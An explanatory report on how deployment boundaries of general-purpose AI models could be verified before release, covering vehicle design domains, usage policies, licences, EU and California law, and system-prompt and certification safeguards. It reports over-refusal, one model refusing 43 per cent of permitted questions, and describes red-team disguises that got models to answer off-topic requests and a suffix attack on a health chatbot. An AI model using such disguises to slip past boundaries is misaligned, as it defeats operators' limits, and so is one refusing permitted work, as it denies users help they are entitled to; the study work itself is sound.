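# Verifying the declared deployment boundaries of general-purpose AI models before release

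## What deployment boundaries are and what verifying them would mean

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Developers usually state limits on who may use such a model, where, for what purpose or subject, and with what tools and connections. Each of these limits is a declared deployment boundary. For example, a company may close its service to people in countries it does not support, or forbid customers to direct autonomous weapons with its model. A health firm may sell an assistant that answers only health questions. A laboratory may test a new model on machines that have no live access to the internet.

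Verifying a deployment boundary before release means having evidence, before outsiders get access, that the boundary will hold to a stated degree. The degree matters because few safeguards work every time, and evidence is much more useful for testing a specific claim, such as that fewer than one forbidden request in a thousand gets through, than a claim that a product is "safe". Engineers of safety-critical systems also distinguish verification from validation. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) explains that verification shows that a system meets its safety specification, while validation shows that it serves its purpose in its real surroundings without unacceptable risk. A boundary needs some of both, since a filter can meet its specification and still miss uses that the developer meant to forbid.

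### The model and the system around it

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a model from a system. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) summarises the model as the trained artefact and the system as that model inside an interface or application. A system in this sense includes the product builder's instructions to the model, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can call and the computers that host it.

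The same use of a model can therefore be within the deployment boundary in one product and outside it in another. Suppose a developer supplies the same model, with identical parameters, to a health assistant and a general chatbot. A request for help with a tax return is outside the health assistant's boundary but within the chatbot's.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives a clinical example of this, in which two products use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer, while the other makes the model ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies before answering. The paper writes the general relation as B = f(M, S, C), where B is the behaviour in use, M the model's parameters, S the scaffolding (prompt, memory, retrieval,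 interface and tools) and C the context (the users, the kind of task and the human oversight). Tests of M alone cannot establish B unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference.

Testing the scaffolding alone is not enough either. The same researchers ran three leading models under four scaffolds and had coders score 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold had produced each one. A prompt meant to help users check the answers raised one model's score to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. The experiment measured help with checking rather than obedience to a boundary, so it is relevant only by analogy. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a safeguard tested on one model will work the same way on another.

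Relins and Birks, who study policing, focus on the model instead. Its open-ended range of tasks and its learned biases carry over into every product, so they want police forces to treat any tool built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose "however narrow its packaged task appears". The two positions are largely compatible, because whether a request crosses a boundary depends on the system, while what happens when the surrounding safeguards fail depends heavily on the model. For example, the health assistant's model can still do taxes without those safeguards, unlike a program built only to classify skin lesions.

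### What boundaries restrict

Some boundaries restrict who may use the system, such as only adults, only licensed doctors or only the developer's own staff. Others restrict where it may be used, usually by country. Boundaries can also restrict what a conversation is about or what the user intends to do with the answer. Subject and purpose are easy to confuse, but a toxicologist and a poisoner can ask the same question about the same subject for different purposes. Boundaries on tools and connections restrict what the system can reach, such as a web browser, a company's database, a payment account or a drone.

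Real limits often combine these kinds. A ban on using a model to direct autonomous weapons restricts a purpose, but a developer might try to enforce it partly by refusing certain customers (people) or by keeping the model away from weapon controls (connections). The mechanism may therefore enforce a different kind of limit from the one the developer wrote down.

### The operational design domain

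Makers of automated vehicles have worked for years with declared boundaries, which they call operational design domains (ODDs). An ODD is the set of conditions under which the maker designed a driving system to function. This definition comes from SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats it and notes that the conditions can cover surroundings, geography, time of day, traffic and the road itself. Standardland's *ODD* includes the example of a vehicle designed to drive only in a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

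The ODD has legal force in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle sets the ODD, and the vehicle must detect when an ODD condition is no longer met and anticipate when it is about to leave the ODD. These conditions include rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings, road category and, where relevant, geographical area. At the ODD's boundary, the vehicle performs a "minimal risk manoeuvre", stopping in the safest place available, normally without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared.

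According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the maker must show that the vehicle drives safely under the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the maker cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough under those conditions, the remedy may be to narrow them.

International rules are moving in the same direction. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, with a shared method of validation, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One part of the package, a draft UN Regulation, is still pending. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. The scheme also goes beyond approval before sale. The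 March draft of the global rules required makers to monitor vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Even on roads and in the air, writing an ODD completely is hard. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that the range of a single parameter may be obvious while the interplay between parameters is almost impossible to define beforehand, for example where it depends on the weather. Their answer is to build the domain from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition *i* lends some "affinity" αᵢ(x), between 0 and 1, to new conditions x that lie near it. The total is

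α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)),

and x counts as inside the domain when α(x) reaches a threshold. Held-out data set the threshold, together with a stated allowance for wrongly excluding good conditions. A monitor can then check during operation whether the system is still inside.

All of this relies on describing conditions as measurable quantities, such as speed, altitude and visibility. No agreed set of measurements determines which questions count as health questions.

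### Khlaaf's proposal for general models

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, proposed carrying the idea over anyway in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, and it reached the preprint server arXiv in June 2026. In a risk assessment, an assessor lists hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to harm, and rates each by its probability and severity. Both ratings depend on the use. A wrong answer that does little harm in a poem may kill someone in a prescription. Khlaaf argues that a model with no stated domain has so many possible applications and risks that the assessment becomes intractable. Aviation regulators do not face this problem because they certify a particular design against particular requirements, never a "generic" aircraft.

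Khlaaf's remedy is a taxonomy with five headings:

- the application or domain, such as human health, law, or security and defence
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data the model learned from
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- the assets at stake

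The assessor fixes one application and works through the headings, looking for hazards that arise from their combinations. In one example, the training data for a skin cancer classifier represent some groups poorly. The domain is human health, the person affected is an end user, the vector is the training data and the characteristic is race. The classifier could misclassify a cancer as benign. The assessor rates the hazard, proposes mitigations, rates it again and repeats until no unacceptable risk remains. A model for many domains needs a separate assessment for each intended use.

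The proposal covers less than the automotive concept it is based on. A car has to detect when it is leaving its domain, whereas Khlaaf uses the headings to organise an assessment. They give a running model no way to detect that it has moved from health into law. Khlaaf also leaves the probabilities open, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns.

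The intractability argument is convincing about overall safety, and Khlaaf and Myers West add that training a model for general tasks multiplies the ways it can fail. The argument is weaker against narrower claims. For example, a laboratory can inspect a machine's network connections without listing every task that the model on it might attempt. So a developer may be able to gather evidence about one boundary even where nobody can assess the model's overall risk.

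Developers also have a commercial reason not to declare a narrow domain, since generality is much of what they sell. Relins and Birks point out that building a narrow tool forces its makers to define the task, collect examples of right answers and measure errors, and that this work made assurance possible. With a general-purpose model, a new application requires only a prompt, and the defining and measuring become optional. Vehicle standards have a counterpart in the "level 5" vehicle, which can drive itself anywhere and whose ODD, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, is simply "unlimited". The standard on that page, which sets out how to specify an ODD, applies mainly to vehicles at levels 3 and 4. An unlimited domain gives an assessor no boundary to verify. Many developers choose a middle course and permit everything except a short list of prohibited uses, usually in a written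 usage policy, but this still leaves the domain unlimited.

### Four questions about any boundary

People who say that a product "is restricted to" some use may be answering any of four different questions:

1. Does the developer state the boundary precisely?
2. Does a mechanism enforce it?
3. Does evidence show that the mechanism works?
4. Will that evidence stay valid after release?

Tesla's Autopilot shows that a manufacturer can declare a boundary without enforcing it. In 2016 a driver using Autopilot died on a divided Florida road with occasional intersections. Tesla had warned owners not to use the system in such conditions, but the software still allowed automated steering there at up to 90 miles an hour, according to BloombergNEF's report on the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The board's recommendations, collected in NTSB's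 *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, treat enforcement and verification separately. They call on manufacturers to build a safeguard that prevents use in conditions for which they did not design the system, and on federal agencies to verify that manufacturers have done so.

A mechanism can also exist but fail. Carmakers commonly checked drivers' attention by monitoring how they handled the steering wheel, but the NTSB judged this inadequate after finding that drivers could disengage for long periods.

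Evidence goes out of date as well. Relins and Birks observe that an analysis of a model's biases describes a single version, and that further training can change the patterns in ways nobody can predict from the previous version. Tests of a boundary have the same problem. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, advises developers to renew their review after a significant update, such as connecting a model to live databases. Such an update can change the system that was tested without changing the written boundary.

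### Three tests for a mechanism

The mechanism mostly determines whether anyone can answer those questions before release. It helps to ask whether the mechanism can detect the condition it must enforce, whether the developer still controls it after release, and whether evidence available before release can put a bound on its failure rate.

Observation comes first because a mechanism can't enforce a condition it can't detect. A car can detect rain with a sensor. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a case where the model can't detect the relevant condition. A phishing email can be an ordinary message with an urgent deadline and a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model drafting the email never receives. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it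 from writing emails. The essay makes exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, rejects blanket statements on either side and argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. That seems right, so it is useful to ask of each boundary where the deciding fact can be detected and whether there is a mechanism at that point.

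A developer's control over a model depends largely on how it releases the model. The Partnership on AI distinguishes access through a hosted service, which lets the developer restrict and monitor use, from open release, in which anyone can download the parameters. After an open release, the developer cannot shut down the systems that other people build with the model. A filter on the developer's own servers, however well it works, has no effect on copies run elsewhere.

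Bounding a failure rate means giving evidence that it is no higher than a stated figure. Industrial safety engineers have a scale for this, which Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce. A safety function at level 1 may fail on 1 to 10 per cent of the occasions that call for it. At level 4 the figure is 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. Showing that a rate is this low takes many tests. If testers make n independent attempts to cross a boundary and none succeeds, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate p is below about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that all n attempts fail, falls to 0.05 near that value. A bound of 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 attempts with no successes, and a bound of 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000.

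That sum holds only if the attempts resemble those the system will meet in use. Unlike rain on a sensor, a determined user searches for gaps in a filter. Khlaaf makes the related point that software failures are systematic, arising from the design rather than at random like the failure of a worn part. An input that gets through once may get through again for everyone who learns of it. The rate at which the mechanism wrongly blocks permitted requests also needs a bound, since a system that refuses everything never crosses a boundary but is useless.

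### What four boundaries would require a mechanism to observe

The ban on users in unsupported countries depends on where a person is. If the wording goes further, it may also depend on that person's nationality or who owns their employer. The service doesn't receive these facts with the request, so the mechanism has to infer a country from a network address, account details and perhaps a payment card.

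Whether a use breaks the ban on directing autonomous weapons depends on what happens after the output leaves the system. A verification mechanism would have to establish whether a machine acts on the output, whether that machine is a weapon, and how much a human decides before it fires. Labels on an aerial photograph or a route between two points may look the same whether they are sent to a delivery drone or an armed one.

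If an assistant is confined to health questions, the mechanism can use the text of the conversation to identify the subject, but it is hard to define what counts as a health question. The category might include a question about an insurer's refusal to pay for surgery, a request for a recipe for someone with diabetes, or a question about the right dose of a painkiller for a dog. Users can also start with a symptom and move to another subject through a series of reasonable steps.

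To verify that a test system has no live internet access, the mechanism has to detect whether data can pass between the test machines and the outside network by any route. It doesn't have to judge meaning or intention. The route could be a cable or a wireless card or, less obviously, an internal server that the model may use for a harmless purpose, such as downloading software, and that has its own internet connection.

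## Usage policies, licences and the legal duty to declare them

Most developers declare their boundaries in a usage policy, a set of written rules that users must follow as a condition of access. Verification depends mainly on which facts determine whether someone has broken each rule, and who can see those facts.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban many uses, including weapons development or use, fraud, real-money gambling, political campaigning and attempts to get round OpenAI's safeguards. They permit other uses on conditions. A company may not offer tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. It also may not automate high-stakes actions without human review in twelve sensitive areas, among them medicine, credit, housing and migration. OpenAI must first approve national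 security and police work, as well as intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models.

Users who break OpenAI's rules may lose access or face unspecified "other penalties", and they can appeal. OpenAI also grants exceptions to individual partners, each limited to an approved use and approved conditions.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, has fifteen sections of bans that apply to everyone. Two of the bans are relevant to boundaries discussed earlier. Users may not give anyone access in breach of Anthropic's list of supported regions, or use Claude, Anthropic's model, to develop or operate software for the targeting or firing functions of weapons. The weapons ban is broader than a ban on directing autonomous weapons, because it applies even when a soldier makes every decision.

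The high-risk chapter of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* permits sensitive uses in eleven areas, such as medicine, insurance and employment, only if a qualified person reviews the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it and the person affected learns that AI was involved. The medical entry covers diagnosing a condition, adjusting a dose and interpreting symptoms, but not general explanations of how an illness works. A firm that sells an assistant for health questions would therefore need a clinician to review some of the assistant's answers but not others, even though all of them are within the firm's own deployment boundary.

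Further conditions apply when Claude controls hardware that could hurt someone, such as a vehicle, a factory press or an infusion pump. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Something other than the model must enforce limits such as maximum speed, force or dose.

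OpenAI used to review many applications before they launched. According to the changelog at the foot of its policy, it reorganised its rules around "App Review" in March 2022. In October it let developers go ahead without waiting for approval, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register applications, choosing to monitor for violations instead. ChatGPT came out three weeks later. The old review let OpenAI reject a product before the public had access, but reviewers could examine only the product a developer described, not what its users would later do with it. Today OpenAI requires prior approval for a few categories and relies on safeguards and monitoring for the rest.

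### Which breaches one conversation can reveal

Developers test their safeguards largely by sending the system trial requests and reading the replies. A clause suits this kind of test if someone could tell from the transcript of a single conversation alone that the user had broken it. Five clauses from the two policies differ considerably in how well they suit it.

Readers can check compliance with Anthropic's ban on sexually explicit content almost entirely from the transcript, because the ban applies to the text itself. They may disagree about whether a love scene in a novel is too explicit, but more facts would not settle that disagreement.

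Anthropic also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". A long transcript can show that the behaviour was sustained. It is harder to judge whether it was needless because, as *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports, Anthropic exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes, and testing and research. A researcher studying how models respond to abuse might type exactly what a cruel user types. According to Goa, Anthropic enforces the rule through Claude's ability to end a conversation, so the model has to infer the user's purpose from the conversation.

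Applying the weapons clause depends even more on facts outside the transcript. A user who asks for help guiding a missile has revealed the purpose, but one who asks for better software to track moving objects in drone footage could be building a weapon or filming a bicycle race.

A transcript is almost useless for checking compliance with Anthropic's human-review rule. If a clinic's software asks Claude for a diagnosis and Claude supplies one, the clinic complies only if a doctor reads the diagnosis before the patient does, and the transcript is the same either way.

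OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to train substitute models covers outputs from ordinary use that someone later supplies for training. Whether a conversation leads to a breach can therefore depend on what someone does with it afterwards.

Of these five clauses, only the ban on explicit content lets a tester measure something close to the actual boundary. The tester can send several hundred varied requests, count the failures and put a bound on the failure rate. For weapons, the same test measures a substitute, such as how often the model helps with requests that mention weapons. A good score is useful, but it doesn't bound how often the model helps users who want help with a weapon but don't mention it.

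Evidence of human review has to come from the customer. A clinic could demonstrate before launch that its software holds every diagnosis until a doctor signs it off, and a tester could try to bypass that step, but neither policy requires ordinary customers to submit such a demonstration. Anthropic's hardware conditions are the easiest to check in advance, because they resemble the requirements on automated vehicles. An engineer can test them without predicting what the model will do, by disconnecting the network to see whether the machine stops, or by sending a command above the speed limit to see whether the controller rejects it.

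### A boundary that changes every year

Anthropic revises its usage policy annually. The current version is the fifth published, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). The previous version, introduced in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), took effect in September 2025 and dealt with cybersecurity and agents, among other things. OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021.

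In Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company describes most of the latest changes as clarifications. For example, it moved existing rules against fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section, after finding state media and commercial firms using Claude to run such networks. But Rijo's comparison shows that some changes moved the boundary itself:

- Anthropic dropped a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data".
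- It took automatically generated content for publication off the high-risk list, so that such content no longer needs human review and disclosure under those rules.
- It banned seeding the web with deceptive content in order to influence the answers of search engines and AI systems.
- It replaced seven broad high-risk categories with the eleven areas and six kinds of physical action.

Anthropic also changed its enforcement terms. It may now act if it suspects a violation, where before it said it might act if it learned of one, and it has added warnings and usage limits to the possible responses. Suspicion is a more realistic standard for clauses where no transcript can show whether a violation occurred. It also makes mistaken penalties more likely, so measuring the rate of wrongful suspensions is as important as measuring the rate of missed violations.

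These revisions can make a test result out of date even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a tester in October 2026 asked Claude to write a campaign message tailored to one voter's personal data, and Claude refused. The tester would have recorded a success. Under the November policy, the same refusal might count as a false rejection if the request broke no other rule, such as those on privacy or deception. The October test set might also contain no examples covering the new ban on manipulating AI answers.

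Annual revision can be justified. Anthropic says its revision drew on misuse it had observed during the year, and a policy unchanged since 2023 would barely cover agents that operate browsers or machines. But a one-time check can only show that a system complied with one version of the rules. A developer can reduce this problem by recording which version each test refers to and repeating the tests for every clause that changes. Anthropic published its new text five weeks before it took effect, and OpenAI published its own thirty days ahead, which should be enough time to rerun an automated test set.

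The boundary also differs between customers. Anthropic may agree different restrictions with some government customers, and it offers adjusted safeguards to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. An outsider who tests the standard product learns little about what these customers can do with the model.

### What a licence can do for an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, cannot suspend a user's account as a company hosting its own model can, so it relies mainly on a licence. The licence grants permission to use the parameters on certain terms, which may include a usage policy.

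Meta released its Llama 2 models in 2023 under a licence with an attached policy that prohibited use for military purposes, warfare and espionage. If a user broke the terms, Meta could end the licence, and the user then had to delete the model.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used Llama to build a military tool called ChatBIT. They had further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 military dialogue records. The tool was meant to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions. Meta replied that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke its policy.

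Meta could do little more than that. It could terminate the licence, but it could not delete the researchers' copy, and it had little prospect of getting a Chinese court to order a military institute to do so. The use became public because the researchers had described it in a paper. A group that published nothing might have escaped notice. Within days Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, so whether military use was allowed came to depend on who the user was.

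The legal force of such licences is doubtful even against users who are easy to take to court. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably doesn't protect model parameters, because an automated training process produces them. If so, the developer may have no property right to license. The paper also notes that no developer had yet sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of such terms, although breaches were common. A developer might still sue for breach of contract, but that is difficult against someone who got the files from a third party and never accepted the terms.

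Some licences try to deal with this by requiring anyone who passes the model on to attach the same restrictions. The BigScience project used one of these, a Responsible AI Licence, for its BLOOM model in 2022. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) tested how well restrictions survive in practice by auditing 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5 per cent of the cases where a model passed into an application, the application's makers had removed restrictive clauses by adopting a more permissive licence.

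The audit shows that a restriction often disappears before the final user could read it. It compares licence texts, so it can't show how many people then used a model for something forbidden. A licence is very weak evidence that a boundary will hold against a hostile user, but it can still influence companies that employ lawyers and care about their reputation, and it gives the developer grounds to object in public.

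### What the law makes developers declare

The EU's AI Act makes declared use central to the regulation of AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists the high-risk categories by use, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, determines its "intended purpose" through instructions, technical documents, and promotional and sales material. Because promotional material counts, a firm that advertises a product for sorting job applicants can't easily avoid the high-risk rules by disclaiming that use in its terms of service.

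For a high-risk system, the Act does require tests of the declared purpose before release. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance to suit its intended purpose. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. In most high-risk areas, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside assessor.

These rules don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026. One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October, only the one on quality management had appeared. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), considers the changes largely cosmetic and says that the EU mainly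 bought time.

Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Article 53 and its annexes require them to document the model's intended tasks and the acceptable use policies that apply. The European Commission explains in its guidance that providers must give this information to companies that build the model into their products. Providers must also supply technical documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Article 53 does not require anyone to test whether users obey the policies or whether any mechanism enforces them.

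Many providers of open-weight models don't have to write these documents. The Commission's guidance exempts models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. To qualify, the licence must allow people to use, modify and distribute the model freely. A developer who prohibits many uses may therefore lose the exemption and have more to document than one who permits nearly everything.

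Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. These tests concern large-scale risks and only partly overlap with a usage policy. A provider might test whether its model helps people make biological weapons, a use its policy also forbids, but the Act does not impose a comparable duty to test whether people in unsupported countries can log in.

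The Code of Practice, which providers may follow to show compliance, provides a standard form for meeting the documentation duty. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form has an entry for intended and approved uses. Providers complete it before they put the model on the EU market, keep it up to date and retain it for ten years. A product builder who asks for the relevant information should normally get it within 14 days. The Code encourages publication but doesn't require it. For systemic-risk models, the Code also requires a safety report before release and monitoring for violations of usage restrictions afterwards, so checks on whether users respect the restrictions mostly happen after release.

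California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as they deploy a new frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The report must give the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these developers. The law doesn't require anyone to show that the published restrictions work.

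| Legal duty | What the developer declares | Who receives it | Test of the declaration before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Intended purpose | Customers and authorities | Yes, usually by the provider itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Intended tasks and acceptable use policies | Product builders, and the AI Office on request | No |
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | The same, plus evaluations of systemic risk | Mainly the AI Office | Only where a systemic risk overlaps with the policy |
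| Code of Practice documentation form | Intended and approved uses | Product builders and the AI Office, on request | No |
| California's SB 53 | Intended uses and general restrictions | The public | No |

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to go beyond paperwork and evaluate general-purpose models, even before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has no duty to inspect each new model. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office began by asking for information, sending its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

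There is also no official standard for such an inspection. The Commission has not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research, and points providers to the Code instead. An inspector checking whether a ban on weapons use is effective would have to decide what counts as an adequate test.

### Whether an exclusion should relieve the provider of duties

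In December 2022, EU governments agreed a position on the draft AI Act that would have applied many high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but exempted providers that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. This was roughly in line with the view that it may be unfair to regulate a developer as though it had permitted uses its terms forbid. The exclusion had to be made in good faith, and it would not have counted if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider that learned of misuse would have had to act against it.

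The best argument for such an exemption is that a hospital knows its patients, its staff and what happens after a wrong answer, while the model's developer knows none of this. Khlaaf's argument that nobody can assess a model for an unlimited range of uses also supports some relief, because preparing for every high-risk use might be impossible. It also seems reasonable to hold customers responsible if they ignore a clear prohibition. Without the exemption, a small developer that publishes a model for free might stop publishing.

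Opponents replied that a disclaimer takes almost no effort to write. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, argued in a policy brief of April 2023 that developers shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility through a standard legal disclaimer, because the duties would then fall on companies further down the chain, which often lack the money, access and ability to reduce the risks. For instance, a clinic can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. Incentives are also a problem, since a developer could forbid medical use in its terms and still collect fees from clinics. The condition about expected misuse partly answered these objections, but the makers of a popular general-purpose model can nearly always expect some misuse, so a strict reading of the condition would have exempted hardly anyone.

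The final Act dropped the broad exemption. A provider of a general-purpose model must meet its Article 53 duties whatever its terms prohibit, unless the open-source exemption applies. But Article 25 contains a narrower version. A company that repurposes an existing system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The original provider must then normally hand over information and help with compliance, but not if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

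Suppose that, once these rules apply, a hospital uses a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to see first, although the chatbot's terms forbid it. The hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must test it for that purpose. Because the chatbot's maker excluded this use, it doesn't have to give the hospital the documents or technical access needed for meaningful tests. This exemption is a reasonable way to discourage the hospital from starting, but if the hospital goes ahead anyway, its patients are less protected than they would have been without the exclusion.

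It would make more sense for an exclusion to relieve a developer only of duties that depend on knowing the particular use, such as a clinical trial in a particular emergency department. The developer should keep the duties that only it can perform, including documenting the model, maintaining its own safeguards and acting on breaches it learns about. It could reasonably earn further relief by providing evidence that a mechanism enforces the exclusion. For a hosted chatbot, this evidence might include how often the chatbot ranks emergency patients when testers ask, and how often it wrongly refuses to explain to a nurse how triage works.

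## Limits built into the model and its outputs

A firm that sells a health-only assistant can usually tell from the text of an answer whether it is about health, an advantage that a developer trying to enforce a weapons ban lacks. The firm can therefore try to enforce its boundary inside the product, most easily by telling the model to discuss only health.

### Instructions to the model

Product builders usually do this in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before each conversation. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well it works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a medical scheduler and a bank's help desk. Each prompt set out what the assistant should answer and what it should refuse, with sample refusals and rules for resisting manipulation. The researchers then asked 3,351 off-topic exam questions, first as they stood and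 then in disguise, after another model had rewritten them to look like part of the assistant's job. These are some of the results for English questions, in per cent:

| Model | Permitted questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
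| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

A firm that tested Qwen-3 only on plain questions would have measured a failure rate below 1 per cent, but the model answered 71 per cent of the disguised questions. After Llama-3.3 answered one disguised question as a human-resources assistant, its refusal rate for further disguised questions in that role fell from 69 to 3 per cent.

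Adding a reminder of the system prompt after each question helps some models. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 refused 85 per cent of the disguised questions and still answered nearly all the permitted ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 43 per cent of the permitted questions, up from 3 per cent without it.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a refusal rate measured on one set of disguises doesn't bound the rate on another. Lei and colleagues rewrote a programming question further and got even leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to answer it, though it was outside the assistant's job. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends explicitly testing such out-of-scope requests, even where the answer would be correct. Those tests are worth running, but they can only cover disguises testers think of.

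### How domain certification works

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) looked for a guarantee that would hold against every way of disguising a request, including ways not yet invented. Their opening example is a health chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud until the user adds a string of odd characters to the request.

The method limits the probability of particular answers. For a prompt x, which is everything the model receives, and an answer y, L(y|x) is the probability that the model L responds to x with exactly y. The deployer also chooses a set F of forbidden answers. F need not contain every off-topic answer. The paper suggests asking whether anyone would want to extract an answer and whether it could do harm. Instructions for tax fraud clearly belong in F. A love poem might too, since the firm pays for the computing, but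 a text that just repeats "The sky is blue" can stay out.

There are two kinds of certificate:

- An atomic certificate covers one answer. It is a number ε(y) such that L(y|x) ≤ ε(y) for every possible prompt x.
- A domain certificate covers all of F. It is a single number ε that L(y|x) doesn't exceed for any prompt x and any answer y in F.

An ordinary chatbot has no useful certificate of either kind, because it will probably repeat a given sentence if a user asks it to.

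To obtain one, the researchers add a much smaller guide model, G, trained from scratch on permitted text only. Because G has learned only from medical text, it gives a passage about tax fraud a tiny probability. G would make a poor assistant, but it only has to estimate how probable an answer is as medical writing, without receiving the prompt.

A procedure called VALID then combines the two models:

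1. L drafts an answer y to the prompt x.
2. The system calculates L(y|x) and G(y), the probability that G would write y.
3. It releases y if log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN. Here N is the length of y in tokens, the words and word pieces that models process, and k is a threshold that the deployer chooses.
4. Otherwise it discards y and L drafts another answer. After T rejected drafts, the system declines to answer.

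The threshold grows with N because differences between the models accumulate. If L gives each token twice the probability that G does, the ratio doubles with every token, even in a good medical answer.

The guarantee follows in a few lines. VALID releases y only if L(y|x) is at most 2ᵏᴺ · G(y). But L(y|x) is also the chance that L drafts y in the first place. So in any one round, the chance that L drafts y and VALID releases it is at most 2ᵏᴺ · G(y). There are at most T rounds, so the combined system M satisfies

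M(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · T · G(y).

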